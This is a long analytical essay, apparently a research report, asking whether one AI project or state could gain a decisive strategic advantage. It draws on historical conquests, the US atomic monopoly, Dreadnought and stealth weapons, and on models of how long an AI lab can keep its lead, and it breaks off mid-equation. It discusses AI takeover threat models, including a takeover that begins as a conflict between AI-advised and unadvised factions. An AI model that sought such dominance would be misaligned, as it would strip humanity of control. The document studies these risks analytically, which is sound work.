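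One clear failure was in China, where a fleet of the ruling Ming dynasty inflicted what de Jesus calls a "resounding defeat" on Portuguese ships under Martim Afonso de Melo in 1522. The Chinese had robust ships and fought with guns they had copied, with some success, from captured Portuguese ones. The Portuguese had arrived in China less than ten years earlier. They got a lasting base on the coast, at Macao, only in the 1550s, and only because local officials allowed it.

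The Mapuche of southern Chile are a harder case for Kokotajlo's argument, because they started with no horses, steel or guns, and no large state. *Explaining outcomes of asymmetric conflicts revisited* (Disi Pavlic, 2017) reports that epidemics killed up to 80% of them. The Spaniards also had hundreds and sometimes thousands of Indigenous allies there. The Mapuche still did not lose, so a modest advantage in technology and experience, together with disease and local allies, was not always enough for conquest.

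At first the Mapuche lost many battles. They fought in large formations, following religious custom and prizing individual bravery, and lost three thousand men at Andalién. But in 1553 they killed the Spanish governor at the fort of Tucapel and forced the Spaniards out of all but one of the Spanish settlements in Mapuche territory. Americas Quarterly reports that one Mapuche leader, Lautaro, had been a Spanish captive and later led a march on the Spanish capital, Santiago. The Spaniards struggled for five years, until reinforcements from Peru helped them retake their settlements.

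Over the following decades, the Mapuche learned to ride, built forts and replaced mass attacks with ambushes by small groups that took turns fighting. They moved their fields to remote valleys and planted wheat, a European crop, because they could harvest it faster than maize. In December 1598, about 150 of them came across the camp of another governor at Curalaba. He had posted no guards, and they killed him and most of his men. In the uprising that followed, Spain lost more than half its settlements in Chile.

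In 1600 the Spanish crown granted the colony 82,500 pesos a year for three years, expecting that to solve the problem. By 1606 it was paying 293,000 a year to maintain the only permanent army in Spanish America, but the frontier stayed at the Bío-Bío River. The Mapuche kept their independence until the armies of Chile and Argentina conquered them in 1883.

Historians disagree about why the Mapuche succeeded. Many point out that they had no emperor for the Spaniards to capture. Disi Pavlic finds this insufficient, because most other societies without a central ruler also fell. He puts more weight on the switch to guerrilla warfare and on the cultural distance between the two sides, which left the Spaniards poorly informed and unable to tell fighters from everyone else. *Conquest, Natives, and Forest*, which covers the years up to 1553, credits good wartime organisation and skill at fighting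 in woodland. The Mapuche may also have been lucky to face the shock in stages, with sixty years to learn between the first Spanish attack and Curalaba, compared with two years for the Aztecs.

### Surprise, warning and wealth

Initial wealth was a poor predictor of who won these wars. Cortés, Pizarro and Babur each defeated a state far richer than their own force, by using other people's resources or by attacking before the enemy had mobilized its own. Capability here includes knowing whom to befriend and when to attack, as well as having good weapons.

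The conquerors had more resources than one would expect of such small forces. Their ships, steel and horses came from economies that had developed them over centuries, and Albuquerque's government sent him reinforcements. None of these cases involves a band of 500 without such backing, which would be a closer match for a small firm or a single AI system.

Surprise seems to have been the most important condition. Tenochtitlan had fallen eleven years before Atahualpa walked into Pizarro's ambush, but he had apparently never heard of its fall. A modern government would learn within hours that a neighbouring country's ruler had been kidnapped. Guns also spread wherever people traded and fought with each other, and within ten to forty years the first users had lost most of their advantage over well-organised states. An early adopter might be in Pizarro's position if outsiders could not copy or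 understand its technology, but not simply because it had the technology first.

A small force can still win through allies when its opponents have been warned about it. The Tlaxcalans had fought the Spaniards and knew they were dangerous, but joined them because they had a worse enemy in the neighboring Aztec Empire. Rival governments or parties today could make the same choice. Kokotajlo therefore imagines that an AI takeover might begin as a conflict between people with AI advisers and people without them.

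But each of these conquerors could rely on most of the world to stay out of the war. The states of Europe, China and India had no reason to defend Tenochtitlan, and few of their rulers knew it existed. Anyone trying to dominate the whole world would eventually threaten their own allies, who could change sides if they realised this in time. Most of the Mapuche who had been helping the Spaniards changed sides in the uprising after Curalaba or were killed by those who did.

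## States that had a new weapon first

Cortés and Pizarro attacked empires that had never seen a horse or a gun, but a modern great power's rivals usually know about its new weapon and are already trying to build their own. The four-year American monopoly on atomic bombs is the best candidate for a decisive lead in the twentieth century.

### The atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

For most of those four years, the United States had very few bombs. These are the official figures from the Department of Energy.

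| | 1945 | 1946 | 1947 | 1948 | 1949 | 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombs in stock | 2 | 9 | 13 | 50 | 170 | 299 |
| Total yield (megatons) | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 1.25 | 4.19 | 9.53 |

Even these numbers overstate how many bombs were ready for use. In the spring of 1947, the stockpile probably held parts for only seven bombs, none of them fully assembled. The government guarded the total so closely that in 1949 Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the country's atomic energy law, complained that almost nobody knew whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) describes his speech.

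According to *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle 2026), the Air Force would also have had trouble delivering the bombs. In 1947 the Strategic Air Command, which was responsible for atomic attacks, was at half strength and had only 22 aircraft that could carry atomic bombs. The civilian Atomic Energy Commission kept the bombs and told few officers what the weapons could do. The B-29 bomber could not reach some Soviet targets and return, so Air Force leaders quietly accepted that some crews would fly one-way missions. Crews might also have failed to find their targets, because their maps and photographs were often out of date and the United States had no spies inside the Soviet Union before 1949.

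The war plans assumed a much stronger force than the United States had. In September 1945, a study that General Norstad (1945) circulated assumed that the country had to be ready to attack any other world power or combination of powers. It identified 66 cities that contained nearly all Soviet aircraft and tank production. The 1947 plan Broiler would have used 34 bombs on 24 cities, including seven bombs on Moscow. Its planners expected to have at least 100 bombs, but the United States had only about 50 in June 1948.

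### What the bombing would have achieved

The best contemporary estimate comes from *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, May 1949). Six officers, two each from the Army, Navy and Air Force, assessed a plan to attack 70 Soviet cities in about 30 days. They assumed that every bomb would reach its target, because the Joint Chiefs of Staff were studying the chances of that separately.

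Even so, Harmon and colleagues expected Soviet industry to lose only 30–40% of its capacity, and not permanently. The attack would kill as many as 2.7 million people and injure another 4 million, but the Soviet Union had lost about ten times as many lives in the war against Germany and had kept fighting. They concluded that the attack would not make the Soviet government surrender or seriously weaken its control. They thought it would convince most Soviet citizens that their government had told them the truth about foreign powers, and make them more willing to fight.

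The bombing would not have saved Western Europe. In 1948 the Soviet Union and its allies had about 250 divisions, while the Western powers had fewer than 20 in Europe. Harmon's committee thought that the Soviet army could still advance quickly into Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, although fuel shortages would slow it later. The committee nevertheless recommended using the bomb early in any war, because nothing else could do so much damage so quickly.

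The committee's numbers are more reliable than its psychological conclusions, which the Joint Chiefs described as informed opinion on a controversial matter. The Navy also had a reason to play down atomic bombing, since it was competing with the Air Force for money. But the Air Force officers signed the same conclusions, and the assumption of perfect delivery made the attack look more effective than it was likely to be.

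A few years later, WSEG, a Pentagon group that evaluated weapons, estimated that an American atomic offensive would kill 60 million people in the Soviet bloc and destroy 118 of the 134 major Soviet cities. By then the Soviet Union had atomic bombs too. The United States could therefore do far more damage after it lost its monopoly than while it had one.

### What the United States gained, and how the monopoly ended

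Japan surrendered within days of the atomic attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. But it had already lost most of its navy, ordinary bombing had burned many of its cities, and the Soviet Union declared war on it that same week. Historians still disagree about how much the bombs contributed to the surrender.

American leaders hoped the bomb would also make the Soviet Union more cooperative. At a conference in September 1945, Secretary of State James Byrnes reportedly told the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that he would pull an atomic bomb out of his "hip pocket" if Molotov didn't stop stalling. The conference ended without agreement. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control and eventually giving up its own bombs, but the Soviet Union refused.

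The physicist Herbert York lists several further setbacks in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*. In 1948 communists seized power in Czechoslovakia, and Soviet forces blocked the land routes to West Berlin. In early 1949 Chinese communists captured Beijing, and soon won the civil war. During the Berlin crisis the United States sent B-29s to Britain, but they could not carry atomic bombs, and the United States broke the blockade by flying in food and coal.

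The bomb may have prevented a Soviet attack. Stuart Symington, the civilian head of the Air Force, argued in 1948 that only the fear of atomic retaliation kept the Soviet Union from attacking. But that November the National Security Council concluded that Soviet leaders were not looking for a war. We can't tell how much the bomb deterred them because we don't know what they would have done if it hadn't existed.

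Espionage helped end the American nuclear monopoly. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American bomb, gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium design, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. By a common estimate, spies saved the Soviet programme a year or two. The Soviet government still had to obtain uranium and build reactors and processing plants, at enormous cost, while the country was recovering from invasion.

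Some of the physicists who built the American bomb warned in June 1945 that their country could not keep the discovery secret for long. War planners were more optimistic and expected a Soviet bomb in about 1952. It came three years early, which gave a major push to American work on the hydrogen bomb, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Making the H-Bomb* (2009).

### Could the United States have dominated the world?

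The United States kept its arsenal small partly by choice, which is the best argument that it could have done much more. It had the world's largest economy, and its factories had come through the war undamaged. But it sent most of its soldiers home, and by 1947 it had cut the Air Force from 230 groups of aircraft to 55, of which only two were fully effective. For the 1950 budget, the armed services asked for $29 billion and President Truman allowed at most $15 billion. A government that wanted to rule the world would have spent far more. Some people did want to exploit the monopoly, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control.

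More money would not have produced a large arsenal immediately, because uranium was scarce and reactors took years to build. In November 1948 the Atomic Energy Commission expected to have about 400 bombs three years later, according to Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Eleven*. The official figure for 1951 is 438. The United States could therefore attack while it had too few bombs to win, or wait until it had enough and risk that its rival would have some too.

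The monopoly therefore probably did not give the United States a decisive strategic advantage with the forces it actually had. In 1946 or 1947, the United States could have destroyed a few cities. By 1949 it could have crippled much of Soviet industry, but the Soviet army would probably have occupied Western Europe in the meantime, and driving it out would have meant another long land war. If the United States had stayed fully mobilised from 1945, it might well have won such a war, but victory would have depended on its wealth, allies and army as well as the bomb. The United States would then have had to occupy the largest country on earth and stop everyone else from building bombs.

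### HMS *Dreadnought*

Britain's battleship *Dreadnought* greatly reduced the value of the fleet that had made Britain the leading naval power, whereas the atomic bomb did not make the rest of the American arsenal useless. *Dreadnought* entered service in 1906 with ten large guns, while earlier battleships carried a mixture of large and medium ones, and its steam turbines made it faster. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) credits the ship with the firepower of two or three older battleships.

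Britain built HMS Dreadnought in secret and at record speed. *Lessons of the Dreadnought* (2006) explains that ships of that size could not pass through the Kiel Canal, which linked Germany's naval bases. Germany would have to widen and deepen the canal as well as build the ships, and in theory the cost would keep it from competing.

Germany paid for both, even though its navy had ignored early information about the new design and its naval minister, Alfred von Tirpitz, had discouraged turbine research to save money. Gilli and Gilli estimate that Germany matched *Dreadnought* in three to five years. By the First World War its ships had better armour than Britain's and, by some accounts, better guns. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45% of British shells and 2.3% of German ones hit their targets. Britain stayed ahead by building more ships, and had 28 dreadnoughts at Jutland to Germany's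 16.

Military Strategy Magazine uses the term "Dreadnought effect" for a new weapon that does the most harm to its owner's existing forces. The political scientist Leo Blanken and the economist Jason Lepore have modelled when a leading state should hold back a new weapon to avoid this. The state with the largest stock of current weapons has the most to lose when they become obsolete, and its rivals can copy the new weapon.

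Suppose, for example, that the leader has 40 battleships and its rival has 20, and that each replaces ships only as they wear out. The leader then introduces a new type that makes all the old ones worthless. Both countries can build four new ships a year, but the rival needs three years to copy the design before it can start. After three years, the leader has 12 new ships and the rival has none. After six years, the leader has 24 and the rival has 12, the same two-to-one ratio as before. After ten years, the leader has 40 and the rival has 28, a smaller lead than the 40 to 20 it would have kept without the new type.

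If copying took twenty years, the leader would have 80 new ships before its rival had any, so it should go ahead. It should also go ahead if the rival is about to introduce the new type, since the leader's old ships will soon be worthless either way. Britain was close to this situation in 1905, because the United States and Japan were already planning battleships with mostly or only large guns. Holding back might have gained Britain a year or two.

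*America Needs a New 'Dreadnought Strategy'* (Blanken, 2017) recommends that the United States slow some of its military research to avoid helping dangerous rivals catch up. The advice is sensible only if the leading country can tell how close its rivals are, because a government that guesses wrong gives up its old advantage without gaining a new one.

### Stealth and precision weapons

The American lead in stealth aircraft lasted much longer. In the 1970s the United States invested heavily in electronics, satellites and computer networks to make up for the Soviet Union's larger forces in Europe. This work produced aircraft that radar could hardly detect and many bombs and missiles that could steer themselves to a target. The first stealth attack aircraft, the F-117, entered service in 1983.

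Most of the world first saw these weapons at work in the Gulf War of 1991, when F-117s bombed heavily defended targets in Baghdad. The United States had only a few dozen F-117s there, and less than a tenth of the bombs dropped on Iraq were guided. In 1999, NATO forced Serbia to withdraw its troops from Kosovo without losing anyone in combat, though a Serbian crew shot down an F-117 with a missile designed around 1960. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, about two-thirds of the bombs were guided, and American forces took Baghdad in three weeks.

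These victories did not give the United States lasting control even of the countries it defeated. After 2003 it spent years fighting insurgents in Iraq. In 2014 a much smaller force from Islamic State drove the Iraqi army, which the United States had trained and equipped, out of much of the north. *Strategic advantage in a competitive age* (Black, Dascalu and colleagues, 2023) attributes that victory to Islamic State's will to fight and the public support it had built. The United States also never tested its advantage against a major power. Russia and China both had nuclear weapons throughout the period, and Russia seized Crimea in 2014 without facing American forces.

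Cost limited what the United States could do with its lead in stealth. The Air Force planned to buy more than 700 F-22s, its most advanced stealth fighter, and later cut the plan to 381, according to the Mitchell Institute (2021). Production ended with fewer than 200. War on the Rocks' *A Cold War Legacy* argues that stealth costs more and takes longer to develop than the emerging technologies for countering it. The United States also had less reason to pay for stealth once the Soviet Union was gone.

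Precision weapons spread sooner than stealth aircraft. In 2015 Russia hit targets in Syria about 1,500 kilometres away with cruise missiles fired from ships in the Caspian Sea. In 2019 drones and missiles damaged Saudi Arabia's largest oil-processing plant, an attack the United States blamed on Iran. Neither Russia nor Iran had a stealth fighter in regular service at the time. Both technologies came out of the same American effort, so the difference must come from how hard they are to copy and use.

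### Why some weapons spread faster than others

One of political scientists' two main explanations is Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), he argues that the spread of a new way of fighting depends on how much it costs and how far an organisation has to change to use it. The organisation may have to change its recruitment, training and doctrine, and its senior officers may have to accept a method that makes their own skills less important.

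Horowitz applies the theory to battle fleets, aircraft carriers, nuclear weapons and suicide bombing. Carriers are expensive, and a navy needs years of practice to operate aircraft from them safely, so very few countries have large ones. Nuclear weapons cost a great deal but do not require a country to reorganise its whole army. Suicide bombing is cheap, yet some established terrorist groups never adopted it because it did not fit how they worked.

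The theory predicts both how fast a weapon spreads and who gains from it. If money is the main obstacle, other rich states should catch up quickly and the richest should benefit most. If the main obstacle is organisational, the leader should stay ahead for longer, but it may be a newcomer with few old habits to give up. States that can't adopt the weapon may look for an ally that has it, or for a way to counter it.

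Organisational flexibility is hard to measure before the result is known. Horowitz measures a terrorist group's flexibility by its age, assuming that older groups are more rigid. Critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF argue that size would be a better measure. The theory is easier to test on cost because the numbers are clearer.

Andrea and Mauro Gilli think Horowitz and most of their colleagues underestimate how hard it has become to build a new weapon. A combat aircraft had hundreds of parts in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 used about 1,000 lines of code, and the F-22 uses 1.7 million. Each added part can interfere with the others, so the number of possible faults grows much faster than the number of parts. Three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar.

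According to Gilli and Gilli, this complexity hurts imitators in two ways. They need specialised laboratories, machine tools and engineers before they can use foreign designs. When Dreadnought was built, a country could borrow much of this from civilian industry, but carmakers have no use for a supersonic wind tunnel. Designs also leave out much of the necessary knowledge, which thousands of engineers have learned by trial and error. The United States lost the ability to make one material for its nuclear warheads after most of the experts left, and spent ten years and more than $90 million recovering it.

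Their main evidence is China's J-20 stealth fighter. Chinese hackers stole about fifty terabytes of data, including designs of American stealth aircraft, and China also obtained the wreck of the F-117 shot down over Serbia. From 2010 to 2015, China spent about $22 billion on developing a fighter engine. The J-20 entered service in 2017, about twenty years after work began, with weak engines and a shape that was easier to detect from the side and rear. The F-22 had also taken about twenty years, so copying saved China almost no time. It did save some money, as a J-20 cost an estimated $100–120 million and an F-22 about $143 million.

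This is good evidence that stolen plans are not enough, but the contrast with Germany is smaller than it looks. Gilli and Gilli compare Germany's three to five years with China's twenty, but they count Germany's from the launch of *Dreadnought* and China's from the start of its own project. Counted from when the leader's weapon entered service, Germany took about three years and China about twelve. Some of their claims about the J-20's weaknesses also rest on anonymous sources, and they infer its sensor problems partly from reported problems with its flight software. The American lead was long but not permanent, as China has since put the J-20 into mass production with Chinese engines and shown a second stealth fighter, the J-35.

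The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) also objects that governments would not need export controls if complexity alone protected advanced weapons, and that countries buy much of what they can't make. One of the Gillis' own examples supports this. Soviet spies learned how the United States made quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet machine tools were not precise enough to produce them. In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union got around the problem by illegally buying better machines from Japanese and Norwegian companies.

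Horowitz and the Gillis agree that rivals do not automatically catch up and that money alone may not be enough, but they disagree about which step in catching up is hardest. If a rich state stole the complete plans for a new fighter, Horowitz would expect it to have the aircraft fairly soon, but perhaps to use it badly if its air force refused to change. The Gillis would expect years of failed engines and faulty software before the state had a working aircraft.

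The Soviet bomb fits both views. The Soviet Union could find the money and did not have to reorganise its army. The 1940s design was also still simple enough for spies to describe. Stealth fits the Gillis' view better, because China had plenty of money and badly wanted the aircraft. Guided missiles and cheap drones fit Horowitz's view better, because many countries can now build them and armies differ mainly in how well they use them.

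Being first may also matter less than having the industry to exploit a new technology. *Engines of power*, a study of how armies adopted electricity, notes that Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in 1904 but could not take full advantage of the new technology because it lacked an electrical industry like Britain's.

A rival can also prevent domination without copying the leader's weapon. Gilli and Gilli point out that countermeasures cancel an advantage but don't give a country the same abilities, which matters if it wants to project power far from home. A country that only wants to avoid conquest needs much less. China could not match the F-22 in 2005, but it could threaten the air bases that American fighters would need and, as a last resort, American cities.

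Each lead in the table runs from the leader's first successful use or deployment to a rival's first comparable one. The dates for precision weapons are the roughest, because several countries had some guided weapons before 1991.

| Lead | Length | Stock during the lead | What the leader gained | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: *Dreadnought* battleships | About 3 years (1906–1909) | One until early 1909, then four | A brief lead in quality, at the cost of making its older fleet obsolete | Germany built its own |
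| United States: atomic bombs | 4 years (1945–1949) | From 2 to about 170 bombs | A part in Japan's surrender and perhaps some deterrence, but few Soviet concessions | The Soviet Union tested a bomb, with help from spies |
| United States: stealth aircraft | 34 years (1983–2017) | 59 F-117s, 21 B-2 bombers, fewer than 200 F-22s and the first F-35s | Quick victories over Iraq and Serbia, but no lasting control of Iraq | China introduced the J-20, which was at first inferior |
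| United States: precision weapons in large numbers | About 24 years (1991–2015) | Under a tenth of the bombs used on Iraq in 1991, about two-thirds in 2003 | Much of the success in the same wars | Russia, Iran and others used their own |

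## How a head start shrinks or grows as progress speeds up

Britain led in dreadnoughts for about three years, and the United States led in stealth aircraft for more than thirty. If technology advanced ten times as fast as it did then, three years would bring as much change as thirty did, so a short lead might be worth as much as a long one. Kokotajlo (2019) used this idea in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* to argue that one AI project could become able to take over the world even if AI improves gradually.

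Kokotajlo was answering people who expected AI to resemble the Industrial Revolution, with ideas spreading among many projects through trade and theft, and coalitions forming against any front-runner. They often cited Christiano, who had said that the future would be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". Kokotajlo accepted that description but still put the chance of a single project gaining a decisive advantage at 30% or more.

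### From thirty years to four months

Kokotajlo began with the Elo system, which rates chess players so that someone 400 points above an opponent wins about 90% of the time. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have rated about 400 points above the entire world of 1910. He also thought that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the world of thirty years earlier. If progress becomes 10 times faster, the equivalent of that thirty-year lead is three years. If it becomes 100 times faster, the equivalent is 0.3 years, or just under four months, which is a lead technology projects quite often have.

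The leader would also have to keep its lead for a few years. Kokotajlo thought it could, because spying depends on people as well as equipment, and a spy still needs time to rise through a rival organisation. He also saw little pressure on the leader to sell its inventions. For example, the AI laboratory DeepMind was then losing roughly a billion dollars a year, and its parent company kept funding it.

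The thirty-year figure is based on an imaginary war. One reader objected that the German army of 1939 would have run out of fuel in 1910 because industry then could not have supplied it. Real thirty-year leads have also given less of an advantage. In 1913, Germany was still about thirty years behind Britain in industrial output per person, but its weapons were nearly as modern, and Britain could not have conquered it. A thirty-year lead in Kokotajlo's sense has to cover both weapons and the industry that supports them, and no industrial power has had one over all its main rivals.

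### Ideas and years

Kokotajlo retracted a different step, the claim that a leader could keep its lead in time while progress sped up. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains the mistake with a simple model. Each project discovers ideas at a rate proportional to the number it can already use. It can publish a new idea for everyone to use, or hoard it so that rivals have to discover it themselves.

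Suppose no project shares any of its ideas. The leader has 110 ideas, the follower has 100, and both totals grow by 10% a year. The leader is ten ideas ahead, which is one year of the follower's progress. After ten years the totals are about 285 and 259. The lead has grown to 26 ideas, but the follower would still need only one year to make that much progress.

Now suppose that 90% of the leader's new ideas come from the public pool. The first row of the table shows a leader three years ahead. General progress then speeds up tenfold, and the second row shows the position three years later. The lead in time is the lead in ideas divided by the number of ideas the follower gains each year.

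| | Public ideas per year | Leader's own ideas per year | Follower's own ideas per year | Lead in ideas | Lead in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 90 | 10 | 9 | 300 | 3 years |
| Ten times the pace, after three years | 900 | 100 | 90 | 330 | 4 months |
| The same, but the leader finds 30% of its ideas itself | 700 | 300 | 90 | 930 | 14 months |

The leader has hoarded more ideas than before, but the follower now needs only four months to gain as many. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need a lead of 2,970 ideas. Kokotajlo compares building such a lead to turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century.

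A reader asked whether the ability to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time, and Kokotajlo thought this might be a better model. It makes no difference in this example, because thirty years of progress at the old pace also comes to 2,970 ideas. By either measure, the leader has only about a tenth of the lead it needs.

Kokotajlo still believes that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough during such rapid progress, and that leads of this size are common. He also makes an exception for a company that does a large part of the research itself. He thinks a company where 30% of the strategically relevant progress took place at the start would probably gain a decisive advantage. The last row of the table gives this some support, since the leader is fourteen months ahead after three years and its lead grows by about three months a year. A fourteen-month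 lead is still well short of three years, so his guess requires the leader's extra ideas to speed up its own research too, an effect the table doesn't include.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that company-specific methods explain 14–18% of the differences in performance between language models, which gives some idea of how much AI companies keep to themselves. This is not the same quantity as Kokotajlo's 10% or 30%, so it cannot show which of his cases is closer to reality. The study also found that growth in computing power mattered far more than any company's private methods. A leader whose advantage is computing power has few secrets to protect, but it must keep spending more than its rivals.

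### How fast can followers copy?

Kokotajlo's public ideas help both projects equally. A follower can also learn from the leader directly, and Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a study of how rival countries might pause AI development, models this. Each month the follower advances by *a* through its own research and copies a fraction *δ* of the gap *G* between it and the leader. If the leader stops, the follower catches up in

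ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) ÷ *δ* months.

Suppose the leader stops advancing when it is 100 units ahead. Each month the follower copies 13.2% of the remaining gap and adds 3.4 units of its own, so it gains 16.6 units a month at first. Catching up takes twelve months, rather than the six it would take at that initial speed, because the follower copies less as the gap shrinks.

Computing power keeps growing during a pause, which makes the follower's own research faster. In Gan's main example, both sides stop and the gap in capability stays the same, but the time the follower would need to close it falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. A follower that starts six months behind, has as much computing power as the leader and copies nothing catches up in 4.4 months.

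If the leader keeps advancing at a steady speed *v*, then under the same equations the gap settles at (*v* − *a*)/*δ*, and the lead in time is that gap divided by *v*. Suppose the leader in the example becomes ten times as fast, while the rate of copying and the follower's own research stay the same. The gap grows from 100 to about 1,230 units, but the lead in time rises only from 6 months to 7.4. The lead in time can never exceed 1/*δ*, or about 7.5 months, however fast the leader moves. If copying also becomes ten times as fast, the gap settles at about 123 units and the lead in time falls to three weeks.

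The size of the lead therefore depends largely on whether copying speeds up along with research. If progress became a hundred times as fast but copying did not speed up, the leader would be more than seven months ahead, about twice the 0.3 years that Kokotajlo's original argument required. One reader of his essay thought that a slower team might not have time to learn how to use stolen code, but another replied that better AI would speed up that learning too. Kokotajlo expects leaks and spying to lag behind the technology but is unsure whether they will lag enough.

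Gan's numbers are illustrative. The six-month lead and twelve-month catch-up time come from a scenario by Kokotajlo's forecasting group, and in Gan's model, they imply that copying supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress. Nobody has measured that share directly. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that over longer periods, developers with less computing power can catch up even if leading firms keep some of their methods secret, as long as shared progress does not stop entirely.

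### How much would a small project have to grow?

A project that keeps its ideas secret still has to make up for its small size. Christiano's 2014 estimate, as summarized by Grace, was a 10,000-fold increase in productivity for a team with a billion-dollar budget. That would have made the team equivalent to $10 trillion of output, or about 14% of the yearly world average from 2008 to 2017, which was about $74 trillion according to the IMF's *World Economic Outlook*. The IMF's figure for 2026 is about $126 trillion, so the same increase would bring the team to only about 8%.

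The next table shows how much a project would have to grow to produce as much as everyone else combined. It assumes that a dollar of budget initially buys a dollar of output and that the rest of the world does not grow.

| Annual budget | Increase needed | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 126,000-fold | 17 |
| $10 billion | 12,600-fold | 14 |
| $100 billion | 1,260-fold | 10 |
| $1 trillion | 125-fold | 7 |

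A project that doubled its output every year would need seventeen years to grow from a billion dollars to the size of the world economy, or seven years if it started at a trillion. It would have to keep rivals from copying its methods all that time, but the firms Mansfield studied usually learned how a competitor's new product worked within about a year. One reader made a similar objection to Kokotajlo's thirty-year figure, which Kokotajlo had taken from the largest countries and applied to projects perhaps a hundred-thousandth the size of the world economy. Kokotajlo replied that income is a poor guide to who can take over, citing Cortés as an example. Christiano agreed that a major power could pull ahead and win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress sped up, doubting only that a company could do it.

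But Christiano also described how a small company could become dominant without acquiring anything new. A company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90% if people suddenly changed their minds about which resources matter. Suppose it owns 90% of a resource that everyone considers minor. If nearly all production then comes to depend on that resource, the company holds most of the world's wealth.

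Christiano's example of such a resource is capacity for AI research. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* estimates that probably fewer than 10,000 people work on frontier AI. If AI models could do the work of a mid-level engineer, existing data centres could supply the equivalent of millions more. Whoever controlled those computers would suddenly have most of the world's research labour.

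Christiano thought this fairly unlikely, because the change has to be fast and unexpected. If people see it coming, they buy the resource early and its owner loses the advantage. Investors have noticed AI. Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* estimates that the industry's annual spending is about 25 times that of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Investors could still be wrong about which part of the industry will matter most.

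### When can a leader keep its ideas secret?

A technology is easiest to hoard when few people know how it works, its owner does not need to sell it, and rivals cannot examine it. Early industrial machinery was hard to hoard. Britain passed laws to keep it from spreading abroad, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the designs and expertise. The atomic bomb was much easier to hoard because taxes paid for it and no rival could take one apart, but many scientists knew how it worked, and one of them, Klaus Fuchs, passed secrets to the Soviet Union. Stealth aircraft did not have to be sold either, but China managed to examine a wreck.

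Few people know the most advanced methods in AI, but they often change employers. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that confidentiality agreements can protect specific information but cannot stop researchers from taking their general skills and insights with them. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) reports that leading companies now publish fewer papers, but doubts that governments could restrict such information for long. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) judges that companies probably neglect the security of their algorithms more than that of their finished models.

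These secrets do not seem to last long at present. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post from the research group Redwood Research, Buck guesses that joining a leading company would teach him about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. This is an informed guess about knowledge relevant to safety, from someone who already hears a good deal of industry gossip. He adds that 2.5 months would contain far more information if progress sped up.

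Whether an AI company can afford not to sell is more disputed. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's essay, Christiano also argued that selling pays for further research. If a company that doesn't sell starts with the same budget as each of its competitors, and their budgets double every year while its own stays the same, it will have an eighth of the budget each of them has after three years. Kokotajlo replied that a government could tax the whole growing economy to fund a secret project.

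Another reader suggested that a company could sell the use of its technology without handing over the technology itself, as Google does with its search engine. AI companies already do this when they run models on their own servers and charge customers for answers. Selling access this way weakens Christiano's objection, because the leader can earn money while keeping its code. But rivals can still learn something by training their own models on the answers, and Buck thinks developers of freely downloadable models have probably done so on a large scale.

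Competition also limits how long a company can keep a model to itself. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept its first reasoning model, o1, secret for about ten months. Companies have since tended to release models sooner because their rivals are close behind. Buck expects a company that gets well ahead to wait longer, since it could use its best models for its own research without losing customers. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* adds that the company's government might want secrecy for military reasons, and that the company might hide its progress to avoid government control. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) shows in a formal model that a longer delay before release would let a company build a larger lead before rivals could respond.

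## Whether the leading economy could outgrow all others

An AI company can keep its methods secret for a while, but an economy sells its products abroad, where foreign firms can study them. For this reason, economists have mostly expected countries that lag behind to catch up. *Technological Diffusion, Convergence, and Growth* (Barro and Sala-i-Martin, 1997) models the standard explanation. In the model, discoveries in the leading countries set the long-run pace of growth for the whole world. A follower can grow faster than that because copying costs less than inventing. As it runs out of things that are easy to copy, copying gets more expensive and its growth slows.

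Catching up usually takes a long time. Barro reports an "iron law of convergence", by which countries close about 2% of the gap in income per person each year. At that rate, half the gap disappears in 35 years and 90% in 115 years. Some countries may never catch up. In a model by Howitt and Mayer-Foulkes, countries that do their own advanced research and countries that apply other people's inventions eventually grow at the same rate, though the gap between them widens first. The poorest countries keep growing more slowly, and their incomes fall towards zero relative to everyone else's. But in both models, a capable follower grows as fast as the leader in the long run.

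### Growth that keeps speeding up

In a Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the world, Tom Davidson argues that AI might break this pattern. He considers an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI and robots that can do the mental and physical work that people do now. Such an economy could use its profits to manufacture more workers, which today's economies cannot do. The extra workers would produce more output, which would pay for still more workers. Growth would then be superexponential, meaning that the percentage growth rate would itself keep rising.

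Davidson illustrates this with the equation

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

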